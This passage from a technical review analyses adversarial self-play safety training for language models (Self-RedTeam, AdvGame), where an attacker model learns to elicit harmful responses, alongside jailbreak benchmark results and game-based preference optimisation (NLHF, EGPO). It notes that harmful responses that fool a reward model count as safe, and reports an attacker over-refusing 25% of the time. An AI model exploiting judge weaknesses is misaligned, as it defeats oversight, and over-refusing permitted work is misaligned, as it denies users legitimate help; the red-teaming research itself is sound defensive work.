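- The attacker could send a every time, and the defender would then earn r(a). Since the attacker can't gain by switching, r(a) ≥ V.

So r(a) ≥ 0 for every prompt. If the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, that response must be safe, because an unsafe one would score −1.

A similar bound holds near an equilibrium. If the duality gap is g, the same two steps give r(a) ≥ −g, so a defender with fixed responses is safe on every prompt if g < 1. But computing g requires finding the defender's worst prompt, which is the original problem.

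Real language models sample their responses, which makes r(a) ≥ 0 a weak guarantee. A defender that gives an excellent answer worth 1 half the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 the other half still meets it, because its expected reward is 0. Wen and colleagues note in a footnote that Self-RedTeam's guarantee holds only in expectation.

The proof makes four assumptions:

- Refusing earns at least 0 on every prompt. Liu and colleagues set it to exactly 0, for a response that is safe but unhelpful.
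- The reward model is right. The theorem covers what the reward model scores as safe, so a harmful response that fools it counts as safe.
- The attacker may send any prompt. Otherwise the second step fails for the prompts it can't send.
- Training has reached an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that they prove nothing about convergence.

The implemented game fits the third assumption poorly. Its attacker rewrites seed prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, and earns a bonus for preserving the seed's category. Both players also earn a bonus for correct formatting. Liu and colleagues treat these bonuses as constraints on the allowed policies and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But their proof uses an attacker that always sends the same prompt, which the attacker can't do if it must also keep producing harmless prompts. Applying both steps of the proof to only the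 harmful share of prompts repairs it, but the result then covers only the harmful prompts that the constraints permit.

### Why many defenders satisfy the theorem

Suppose there are only two prompts, with these rewards for the defender:

| Prompt | Refusal | Good answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0 | none exists | −1 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 1 | −1 |

At any equilibrium, the attacker sends only the harmful request, because the defender would earn 1 on the harmless one. The defender refuses the harmful request, and the value of the game is 0. Since the attacker never sends the harmless request, the defender can have almost any response to it. It may answer well, refuse, or even give the unsafe answer half the time, because the attacker would still gain nothing by switching. All of these defenders are in equilibrium, including some that are useless or dangerous.

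Wen and colleagues avoid this by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. In the example, only the defender that refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one well meets this requirement. There can still be ties, for instance between two wordings that the reward model scores equally.

The rewards that Liu and colleagues used in training also remove most of the ambiguity. The defender gains one amount if its response is harmless and loses it if the response is harmful. It gains or loses another amount depending on whether it was right about whether to refuse. A perfect response earns both amounts, so the maximum reward is the same for every prompt. If an equilibrium defender earned less than this on any prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. Every tabular equilibrium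 defender therefore refuses exactly the prompts that the classifiers judge harmful and never gives a response they judge harmful, though its wording can vary.

Against a perfect defender, however, every prompt gives the attacker the same reward, so any attacker forms an equilibrium with that defender, even one whose prompts aren't attacks at all.

### AdvGame's unique equilibrium

For a given seed, the AdvGame defender maximises

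Σₐ π_A(a) · [ Σ_d π_D(d|a) R_D(a, d) − β KL(π_D(·|a) ‖ ref_D(·|a)) ].

R_D is the defender's reward and ref_D is its reference policy. KL is the average of log(π_D/ref_D) over the defender's own responses. The attacker maximises

Σₐ π_A(a) U(a) − β KL(π_A ‖ ref_A),

where U(a) is its expected reward from prompt a, given how the defender responds.

With tabular policies, the defender can choose its response to each prompt separately. The attacker's probability π_A(a) only multiplies the bracket for that prompt, so it doesn't affect which response policy is best. Define

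π*_D(d|a) = ref_D(d|a) · exp(R_D(a, d)/β) / Z(a),

where Z(a) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the bracket turns it into

β log Z(a) − β KL(π_D(·|a) ‖ π*_D(·|a)).

A KL term is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise, so π*_D is the only best choice. It doesn't depend on the attacker, so we can hold it fixed and solve the attacker's problem the same way. If U* is the attacker's expected reward against π*_D, its only best policy is

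π*_A(a) = ref_A(a) · exp(U*(a)/β) / Z_A,

and the pair (π*_A, π*_D) is the only Nash equilibrium.

The argument fails for any prompt with π_A(a) = 0, because the defender's response to that prompt has no effect on the defender's objective. The attacker's KL penalty prevents this. With the penalty, the attacker's best policy gives positive probability to every prompt that its reference policy could produce, and a softmax never outputs an exact zero. The defender's response to every prompt therefore affects its objective, and the Nash equilibrium is also subgame perfect.

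In theory any positive probability is enough, but training uses only the prompts it samples. An AdvGame run samples at most 64,000 prompts (1,000 steps, 32 seeds per step and two prompts per seed), so a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has only about a 6% chance of appearing during the run.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, bound how long full coverage takes. They assume that there is a finite set of N attacks, that repairs work and last, and that each attack that still succeeds has at least an ε chance of being discovered in each round. The expected time to cover all the attacks is then at most N/ε rounds, and ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough with probability 1 − δ. For a million attacks, ε of one in a million and δ = 1%, the second bound is about 18 million rounds.

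They add that a diverse set of attacks does not establish the minimum chance ε. This applies to one of Self-RedTeam's main results. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic from a list of 35. With co-training, the most common tactic accounted for 30%. The attacks became more diverse, but that puts no lower bound on the chance of finding any particular weakness.

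### Why monotonicity is not the reason

The derivation gives a unique equilibrium because the defender has a best policy that doesn't depend on what the attacker does. It doesn't use the fact that the players are opponents, so it would give a unique equilibrium even if the attacker's reward were identical to the defender's.

AdvGame can fail the monotonicity test even with exactly opposite rewards. The attacker's probabilities weight the defender's KL penalty, and the attacker's objective has no matching term to cancel this. Suppose the attacker sends a certain prompt with probability p, and the defender responds to it safely with probability q. The defender earns 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, the attacker earns the negative of this, and the reference policy is safe with probability q₀. For p and q, the symmetric part of the Jacobian has the determinant

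β² · [ 1/((1 − p)q(1 − q)) − ¼(logit q − logit q₀)² ],

where logit q = log(q/(1 − q)). At p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.01, the bracket is 4.44 − 5.28, which is negative. The operator is therefore not monotone for any β, although the equilibrium is unique. The convergence guarantees for monotone games don't cover this case. With tables that hardly matters, since we can solve for the defender first and then for the attacker.

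### The seed that the defender can't see

The rewards in AdvGame depend on whether the seed was harmful or harmless, but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their equilibrium defender depends on the seed. This is a problem if a harmful seed and a harmless seed can lead to the same prompt.

Let p now be the probability that the seed behind a given prompt was harmful. Suppose the defender earns 1 for deflecting a harmful seed or complying with a harmless one, and its reference policy does each half the time. Its best probability of deflecting is

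1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2p)/β)).

For β = 0.1, this is 88% at p = 0.6 and 12% at p = 0.4. But p depends on how the attacker rewrites each kind of seed, so the defender's best policy now depends on the attacker, and the uniqueness proof fails.

For some rewards, the game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose there are two prompts and the attacker is rewarded for helping the defender guess the seed. With neutral reference policies and β = 0.1, this game has three equilibria. In one, the first prompt signals a harmful seed; in another, the second prompt does; in the third, neither prompt carries any information. AdvGame differs from this example because its players have conflicting goals. But the published uniqueness proof doesn't use that conflict, and a proof for a defender that can't see the seed would have to.

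### What the KL penalty costs in safety

If the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, the odds of a safe response under π*_D are exp(1/β) times the odds under the reference policy.

| β | exp(1/β) | Safe at equilibrium if the reference is safe 50% of the time | Safe at equilibrium if the reference is safe 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

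With β = 0.5 and a reference that is safe 1% of the time, the defender responds harmfully 93% of the time at the exact solution, so training longer would not help. Reducing the harmful share to less than one in a million from the same reference would require β below about 0.054.

The attacker lowers the average share of safe responses by concentrating on prompts where the defender is weak. Suppose the attacker's reference policy sends two prompts equally often, one from each column of the table, and the attacker earns a reward of 1 for a harmful response. At β = 0.5 it sends the weaker prompt 84% of the time, which lowers the overall share of safe responses from 48% to 20%. At β = 0.1 the defender rarely responds harmfully to either prompt, so the attacker sends the weaker one only 51% of the time.

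However small β is, every harmful response that the reference policy could give keeps some probability, so the responses at AdvGame's equilibrium can't all be safe. The same applies to Self-RedTeam as trained, since Liu and colleagues also use a KL penalty, with β = 0.01, although their theorem omits the penalty.

The two values of β aren't directly comparable, because only the reward difference divided by β matters. AdvGame infers rewards from a judge's choices between pairs of responses. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward difference is the log-odds that the judge prefers one response to the other. If the judge prefers the safe response 90% of the time, the difference is about 2.2. At AdvGame's β of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a safe response by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the judge always prefers the safe response, the inferred difference is infinite and the penalty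 has no effect. Paulus and colleagues also test a variant, AdvGame-IPO-MD, that optimises the preference probabilities themselves, which are bounded.

### Should the rewards sum to zero?

Paulus and colleagues reject zero-sum rewards because the attacker could then win by provoking gibberish. Gibberish meets neither of their judge's criteria, which are deflecting harmful seeds by giving safe information on a related subject and complying with harmless ones.

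Instead they swap the criteria, so the attacker earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one. If every response were either a deflection or a compliant answer, this would be a zero-sum game up to a constant. The swap makes a difference only for responses that are neither, such as gibberish, which now earn neither player a reward. A separate check makes the attacker lose if its rewrite changes the seed's meaning.

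The strength of this objection depends on the judge. In Self-RedTeam, classifiers label whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Gibberish in reply to a harmless prompt would presumably count as a harmless non-refusal, which earns the defender the maximum score, so the attacker would have little reason to provoke it.

The experiments don't settle the question. Paulus and colleagues varied the training algorithm, the judge and the attacker, but report no version of AdvGame with zero-sum rewards. Wen and colleagues kept a zero-sum core, used two separate models, and cut the attack success rate on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%. So zero-sum rewards don't prevent large gains. (*GPT-Red*, a larger project from 2026, also trains a separate attacker, and *GPT-Red* (2026) describes its rewards as typically asymmetric.)

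### What breaks when networks replace tables

A network can't choose its response to each prompt independently. If it can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it, it must refuse both with the same probability. The best probability then depends on how often the attacker sends each, as it did with the hidden seed. AdvGame's uniqueness proof needs a separate optimum for every prompt, so it doesn't apply here.

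The proof of safety for the zero-sum game applies better to networks. It requires only that the defender could refuse everything and that the attacker could send any given prompt repeatedly, and a network can come close to both. But the proof doesn't show that an equilibrium exists, and there may not be one, because the policies that a network can represent don't form a convex set.

Sharing weights causes a different problem, because the players can no longer move independently. Consider

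f(x, y) = (x − 1)²/2 − (y + 1)²/2,

where x minimises and y maximises. With separate variables, the only equilibrium is x = 1, y = −1. If both players must use a single number θ, their gradient steps balance at θ = 0. Training stops there, although each player could gain 1/2 by moving alone, so the duality gap is 1. Both steps of the safety proof also fail, since they let one player switch while the other stays the same.

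In practice, Liu and colleagues tell the Self-RedTeam model which role it is playing, and a large network can behave very differently in the two roles. They also normalise the learning signal separately for each role, which they found critical. They chose a single model to save memory and to study whether a model can find and fix its own weaknesses. Wen and colleagues object that opposing goals produce conflicting gradients in the same weights. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

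There is some evidence that the attacker and defender roles interfere. The attacker in Self-RedTeam's Llama-3.1-8B runs refused to write an attack 25% of the time, which suggests that the defender's caution carried over. The refusal rate was 7% for a version of that model with its safety training removed, and at most 0.11% for three Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's existing tendency to over-refuse. The defender still improved.

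### What the trained models achieved

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B with the same judge. AdvGame here means AdvGame-DPO-MD, their main version. All figures are percentages, and the first six rows are attack success rates, where lower is better.

| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed adversarial prompts | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
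| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| PAIR, adaptive attack in readable text | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP, adaptive attack in readable text | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG, adaptive attack in unreadable strings | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| ArenaHard, quality of answers | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

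AdvGame is much safer on every test except GCG, where Self-RedTeam is slightly ahead. A plausible explanation from the theory is that AdvGame's KL penalty keeps its attacker close to ordinary language, so the attacker almost never produces strings like GCG's and the defender is almost never trained against them. Paulus and colleagues deliberately limit their method to readable attacks.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B are more mixed. AdvGame lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but compliance with that benchmark's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Self-RedTeam reduced compliance by a similar amount, to 72.8%. It also lowered the ArenaHard score from 33.6 to 13.6, whereas AdvGame raised it to 41.0.

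Liu and colleagues found smaller side effects in their own tests. Self-RedTeam cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 37.2% for Qwen2.5-14B while slightly improving the model's ability to follow instructions. Training the same model on fixed attacks cut it only to 50.5%. Co-training had a smaller advantage for the 7B model, and no advantage on HarmBench's adversarial prompts (16.1% against 15.9%). An attack spread over several conversation turns still succeeded against the 7B model 80% of the time, down from 88%, so the trained defender is far from the perfectly safe one in the theorem.

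Results also depend on the judge. Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 17.9% for Self-RedTeam's Qwen2.5-7B on the adversarial part of WildGuardTest, while Paulus and colleagues report 22.0% and Wen and colleagues report 25.5%. The theorem assumes a correct reward model, and these differences give some idea of how much plausible judges can differ.

AdvGame's advantage doesn't come mainly from its form of game. A variant called AdvGame-GRPO keeps the two models and the swapped rewards but, like Self-RedTeam, learns from numerical scores. On Qwen2.5-7B its attack success rate was 14.9% on HarmBench, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8%, and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, about halfway between the other two. Removing individual parts of the main version points the same way:

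| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Attacker not trained to find weaknesses | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 |

Training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but hardly changed it on HarmBench. Generating the training text with a running average of each model's weights had a much larger effect. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging stops the models from overfitting to each other's latest changes. They also train the attacker against the better of two sampled responses, so that it faces a slightly improved defender. This is a rough version of the look-ahead in optimistic methods, and it made the final defender slightly better. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) stabilizes training differently, by training the attacker in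 advance so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start.

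## Do game-based and worst-case forms of RLHF have one reachable solution?

AdvGame has a single tabular equilibrium because its defender has a best policy that doesn't depend on the attacker. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the method of Munos and colleagues, the equilibrium is unique even though each player's best policy depends on its rival's, because pairwise comparisons are symmetric and the objective includes a KL penalty. The same symmetry helps extragradient training converge.

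### Preferences that run in a circle

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member ranks the answers consistently. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks C above A above B, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks A above B above C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A stronger cycle than this needs judges whose own choices are circular, perhaps because they look at accuracy in one comparison and at tone in another. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three comparisons, so with consistent judges the three majorities can't average more than 2/3.

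Cycles may be rare in practice. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested PairRM, an AI judge, on model-written summaries and found a cycle in 1.4% of triples. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer one score, differed from PairRM's preference probabilities by about 3 percentage points on average.

When a strong cycle does exist, a reward model represents it poorly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. If most of the training comparisons involve C, the fitted reward is highest for B and lowest for A, although A usually beats B. A language model trained on that reward mostly produces B. A new reward model fitted to its answers then gives A the highest reward, and the one after that gives C the highest. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever a Bradley-Terry model can't fit the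 preferences exactly, the learned reward depends on which policy supplied the data.

NLHF avoids this chase by training against a rival policy. The win probabilities P(π ≻ π′) and P(π′ ≻ π) always sum to 1, so the game is zero-sum up to a constant. With tabular policies, the game is monotone but lacks the curvature that would rule out multiple equilibria.

### Why a KL penalty leaves one equilibrium

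With a penalty of weight β for moving away from a reference policy, the objective becomes

V(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ ref).

Write (Pπ′)(y) for the probability that answer y beats a random answer from π′. The best reply to π′ satisfies

log π(y) = log ref(y) + (Pπ′)(y)/β + constant,

and the rival's best reply has the same form.

Suppose π₁ and π₂ are best replies to each other, and let d = π₁ − π₂. Subtracting their two formulas gives

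log π₁ − log π₂ = −Pd/β + constant.

Taking the inner product of both sides with d turns the left side into KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). On the right, the constant drops out because the entries of d sum to zero. The other term is also zero, because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1, which makes d·Pd half the square of the sum of d's entries. Both KL terms must then be zero, so π₁ = π₂. The same subtraction, with the sign of Pd reversed, shows that any two policies that are each in equilibrium with themselves are also equal. The symmetric equilibrium that Munos and colleagues prove to exist is therefore the game's only equilibrium.

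Without the penalty, any mixture of two tied top answers is an equilibrium policy. As β shrinks, the equilibrium of the penalised game approaches one of these mixtures, but which one can depend on the reference policy rather than on what people want. If the two answers win equally often against every opponent, then at every β the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy gives one answer three times as often as the other, the equilibrium policy does too.

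### The two steps of EGPO

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* applies the extragradient idea to the scores θ that a softmax turns into probabilities. Because the game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides. Each update takes a trial step and then a real one:

θ̂ = (1 − ηβ)θₖ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπₖ

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₖ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ̂.

Both steps start from θₖ and move a fraction ηβ of the way towards the reference scores. The trial step then raises the scores of answers that do well against the current policy πₖ, while the real step raises the scores of those that do well against the trial policy π̂. Stopping after the trial step gives the plain method, online mirror descent.

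With exact preference probabilities, the last iterate converges geometrically to the equilibrium π*:

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)ᵀ KL(π* ‖ π₀).

The published theorem allows steps up to 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. For language, n is so large that the permitted step is practically zero. The dependence on n comes from a loose bound on terms of the form d·Pd′, where d and d′ are differences between policies. The entries of d and d′ each sum to zero, so subtracting 1/2 from every entry of P doesn't change such a term. The term is therefore at most half of ‖d‖₁‖d′‖₁ for any n. With this bound, the noise-free version of the same proof allows steps up to 1/(β + 1/2).

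EGPO can also approach an equilibrium of the unpenalised game. With a uniform reference policy and β = ε/(4 log n), it reaches a duality gap of ε in roughly 1/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Noise in the estimated preferences leaves the geometric rate unchanged but adds a floor of 4σ² log(3n)/β to the bound on KL(π* ‖ π_T), where σ measures the noise. For three answers and β = 0.01, the floor is about 879σ². Lowering the floor to 0.1 by averaging yes-or-no judgments would take about 2,200 comparisons per answer in each half-step. The bound is probably pessimistic because it doesn't improve with smaller steps, which normally average out more noise.

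### Turning the update into a loss

Many earlier methods define each new policy as the solution of an inner optimisation problem, which a trainer can only solve approximately for a neural network. EGPO instead takes one gradient step at a time on a loss adapted from identity preference optimisation (IPO):

E[( log(π(y)/ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/ref(y′)) − (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ))/β )²].

The loss compares how far the policy has raised the probability of y relative to y′ with how much more likely y is than y′ to beat an opponent μ. The opponent is the current policy in the trial step and the trial policy in the real step, and the trainer holds it fixed when differentiating. A single judgment of each answer against a sample from μ can replace the two win probabilities without biasing the gradient.

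If y and y′ are sampled uniformly from all answers, a gradient step on tabular scores with a suitable learning rate reproduces the EGPO update exactly. Uniform sampling isn't feasible for language, since almost every string is meaningless. The experiments approximated it by sampling from the current model at temperature 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely.

### The 0.9 cycle, step by step

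If each of the three answers beats the next in a cycle with probability 0.9, and the reference policy is uniform, then by symmetry the only equilibrium gives each answer a probability of 1/3.

Consider a small error e in the scores, with entries that sum to zero. Near the uniform policy, the softmax turns e into an error of e/3 in the probabilities. Apart from a constant, P is 0.4 times the matrix

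| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

This matrix turns e by 90 degrees and stretches it by √3. The preference term therefore contributes a sideways push of s = 0.4·√3/3 ≈ 0.231 times the error. Treating the plane of possible errors as the complex numbers, with i for a quarter turn, β = 0.01 and η = 1, the one-step update multiplies the error by

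0.99 + 0.231i,

and the squared error by 0.99² + 0.231² = 0.9801 + 0.0533 ≈ 1.033. The policy moves away from the equilibrium.

In the extragradient update, the sideways push acts on the trial error instead:

0.99 + 0.231i·(0.99 + 0.231i) = (0.99 − 0.0533) + 0.2286i.

The squared error is now multiplied by 0.9367² + 0.2286² ≈ 0.930. Two 90-degree turns reverse direction, which produces the helpful −0.0533.

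So the one-step method doubles its distance from the equilibrium about every 42 steps, while EGPO halves it about every 19. The pull towards the reference keeps the one-step scores bounded, so the policy keeps moving around the equilibrium instead of settling on one answer. (If it starts exactly at the uniform policy and has no noise, it stays there.)

A step size of 1 is far above the published limit of about 0.143 for three answers, but within the sharper limit of about 1.96. EGPO therefore converges here from any starting policy with full support, and each step reduces the KL divergence by at least 1%.

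The one-step method can converge if its steps are smaller than about 0.374. At its best step size, about 0.187, it takes around 740 steps to halve the distance. The advantage of looking ahead depends on how strong the cycle is relative to β, and is much smaller when the penalty is large.

### What the EGPO experiments found

In simulations with ten answers and random preferences, EGPO's duality gap fell geometrically, as the theorem predicts. Its advantage was clearest at β = 0.01, while at larger β the one-step method did about as well, consistent with the calculation above.

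For its language experiment, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as the policy and a separately trained copy as the judge. It trained the policy with each method for ten epochs, with β = 0.1, on prompts from a safety dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent according to that judge. Online IPO here means the version that samples its answer pairs from the current policy, and Nash-MD-PG is a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD.

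| Method | Best result against the reference | EGPO's result against the method |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4 | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.9 | 53.3 to 56.0 |
| One-step mirror descent | 72.8 | 56.4 to 57.9 |
| MPO | 71.9 | 50.6 to 53.1 |
| Online IPO | 66.8 | 64.8 to 66.2 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2 | 73.6 to 74.2 |

Each comparison used ten answers to each of 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points if the answers are independent. EGPO's narrow lead over MPO (magnetic preference optimisation) could therefore be chance. MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. The paper treats this as evidence of cyclic preferences, but most of these differences are too small to be strong evidence.

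None of the models tested against EGPO beat it more than half the time. This is weaker evidence than a small duality gap would be, because nobody trained a new model specifically to beat EGPO.

### Nash-MD, MPO and methods without a penalty

Nash-MD keeps the one-step form but replaces the opponent with a blend of the current policy and the reference. This makes little difference in the 0.9 cycle at β = 0.01 and η = 1, where the squared error still grows by a factor of 1.032 per step. Munos and colleagues guarantee convergence only with shrinking step sizes, for which KL(π* ‖ π_T) is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.01, that bound stays above 1 for about the first 80,000 steps.

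MPO's published convergence rate for the last iterate is a factor of 1/(1 + ηβ) per step, nearly the same as EGPO's 1 − ηβ when ηβ is small. MPO also eventually converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but with no stated bound on how long this takes.

Removing the penalty altogether is possible under stronger assumptions. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2025) proves that if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability, the last iterate of the multiplicative form of the optimistic method converges geometrically after an initial phase. The constants depend on the game, so this doesn't contradict the proof that the same method can be arbitrarily slow in the worst case. The 0.9 cycle meets the condition, but a realistic set of answers doesn't, because it would include an answer that loses to all the others,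 and an equilibrium policy would never give that answer.

These results assume that the learner can compute each answer's chance of beating the current policy. When the learner sees only sampled outcomes, Cai and colleagues obtain a slower last-iterate rate of about (d/T)^(1/5), where d is the number of answers and T the number of rounds. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) achieves the best possible dependence on d and T, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner also sees the opponent's answer. Preference training meets this condition because every comparison shows both answers.

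### A Markov chain instead of a game

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proposes an alignment method with no opponent. Given a current answer x, the method draws a new answer y with probability proportional to ref(y)·exp(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) is large if people prefer y to x. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, and the aligned policy is the chain's long-run distribution.

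Each step multiplies the distance to that distribution by at most min(1 − e^(−2u), u), where u measures how far U is from a sum of separate scores for x and y. With a Bradley-Terry model and U equal to the log-odds, u is zero, so one step is enough.

To compare this with the game, let U = (P − 1/2)/β, where P is the preference probability. In the 0.9 cycle, u is then 0.4/β. At β = 1, the guaranteed factor is 0.4 and the actual one is about 0.23. At β = 0.01, the chain almost always jumps to the answer that beats the current one, so it runs around the cycle and would need on the order of e⁴⁰ steps before its starting point stopped mattering. The chain has a unique solution but can't reach it in practice, whereas EGPO easily reaches its solution at the same β.

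Koriyama and Liang show that when u is small, the chain and the NLHF game have the same solution to first order. Both methods, when iterated, start from the RLHF solution, and the second step already includes the first-order effect of cycles. If other judges are as close to transitive as PairRM, two rounds might capture most of the benefit, though this also depends on β. The chain's policy is not in general a Nash equilibrium, so it is not guaranteed to win at least half the time against every rival.

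### Adversaries over rewards, groups and data

In worst-case RLHF, the opponent controls something other than a rival policy. The table covers tabular policies with a KL penalty, except in the last row, which uses a loss on the comparison data instead of the penalised reward.

| Adversary chooses | Convex-concave? | Unique policy? | Unique adversary's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward from a convex set | yes | yes | yes, for answers the reference can give |
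| Weights on annotator groups | yes | yes | if the groups' rewards are affinely independent |
| The distribution of prompts | yes | for prompts with positive weight | not if prompts tie |
| The distribution of comparisons | yes, in the softmax scores | if the comparisons link all answers in both directions | not in general |

Take one prompt and let the adversary pick a reward r from a closed, bounded and convex set. The policy maximises its average reward minus β KL(π ‖ ref). This is linear in r and strictly concave in π, so an equilibrium exists and its policy is unique. The adversary's reward is unique too, although it has no penalty of its own. Because the equilibrium policy is the best reply to r,

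r(y) = β log(π(y)/ref(y)) + V,

where V is the value of the game, and everything on the right is already unique. A learned reward has an arbitrary zero point, so the set must fix one. Otherwise the adversary can lower every reward by the same amount, which reduces the value without changing the policy.

With annotator groups, the adversary chooses weights w, and the policy's reward is the combined reward Σ w_g r_g. The combined reward is unique by the previous argument, but the weights may not be, because the adversary can divide weight between two groups with identical rewards in any proportion. The weights are guaranteed to be unique only if the group rewards are affinely independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others with coefficients summing to one.

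Suppose 70% of people give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the rest do the opposite. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, RLHF on the average reward produces a policy that outputs A 98% of the time. The worst-group policy outputs A and B equally often, and would still do so if the minority were 1%. So the robust solution is unique, but it ignores group size by design.

An adversary that chooses how to weight the prompts has little effect on a tabular policy. As with AdvGame's defender, the best answers to a prompt don't depend on how often it appears, so ordinary KL-regularised training on all the prompts already gives a robust solution. The adversary puts its weight on the prompts with the lowest values. Robust training over prompts can change the policy only when a network has to trade off performance on one prompt against performance on another.

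Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their log loss is convex in the softmax scores, and stays convex when an adversary reweights the comparisons. The best policy is unique if, under every allowed weighting, a chain of recorded wins leads from each answer to every other. If one answer always wins, there may be no solution, as with the unpenalised logistic loss.

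### When the preferences themselves are uncertain

Ahmed and colleagues let the adversary choose both the rival policy and the preference table. The table may differ from the estimated one by a total KL divergence of at most ρ, and both policies carry a KL penalty of weight β. Ahmed and colleagues note that when one adversary makes both choices, the minimax theorem no longer applies and the unique equilibrium of NLHF is lost.

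With at least two answers and a reference that gives each a positive probability, this game has no Nash equilibrium for any ρ above zero, because its value depends on who moves first. If the adversary moves first, the policy can copy the rival and get a payoff of exactly 1/2 under any table. If the policy moves first, the adversary can change the table slightly in favour of some answers and shift the rival towards them, which pushes the payoff below 1/2.

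The robust policy is still unique. The KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the policy for any fixed rival and table, and taking the minimum over the adversary's choices preserves this. In the 0.9 cycle with a uniform reference, the robust policy is uniform by symmetry, but the adversary has at least three equally damaging choices, which differ only in the answer they favour.

The penalty on the rival makes the worst choice hard to find in general, because finding it requires minimising a concave function over a convex set. Without the penalty, the worst rival would always give a single answer, and the search would split into one convex problem per answer.

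Ahmed and colleagues solve a substitute game in which changing the table carries a penalty γ. If βγ is always at least 1/4, the substitute is convex-concave, and the optimistic method's average policy converges. The substitute's value can differ from the original's by up to ρ times the smallest allowed penalty, so the error bound is at least ρ/(4β) unless a further assumption holds. In their tabular experiment, β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2 make this bound 1, the whole range of a win probability. They solve the adversary's problem exactly in that experiment and say their guarantees don't cover it.

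The measured results are better than the bound suggests. On 60 prompts with three cyclic answers each, Nash-MD's worst-case value at ρ = 0.2 was 0.032 below the optimum, while the robust policy's was within 0.0014 of it. However, policies trained for more uncertainty than they faced (ρ = 0.4, when the actual budget was 0.05 or 0.1) did worse than Nash-MD on average.

A second test used 8,000 film-review prompts and three simulated groups of annotators. It scored the robust policy by the share of perturbed preference tables under which the policy wins at least half the time against Nash-MD. The policy scored at least 76.6% in every setting, but an exact copy of Nash-MD would score 100%, so the score gives little information about the size of any improvement.

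The summarisation test is more informative. Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using PairRM's preferences, then used three other AI judges to compare it with Nash-MD on 1,000 prompts. The robust model won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of six settings, and 49.2% in the other. No single training budget gave the best results with all three judges.

### What softmax and network parameters change

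Switching from probabilities to softmax scores keeps the equilibrium policy unique, but the objective is no longer concave in the scores. An ordinary policy gradient also scales each answer's update by its current probability, so an answer with probability 0.001 changes very slowly. EGPO avoids this by sampling uniformly. In EGPO's simulations, the online IPO variant that samples pairs from the current policy failed to converge geometrically, even with exact gradients and a tabular policy.

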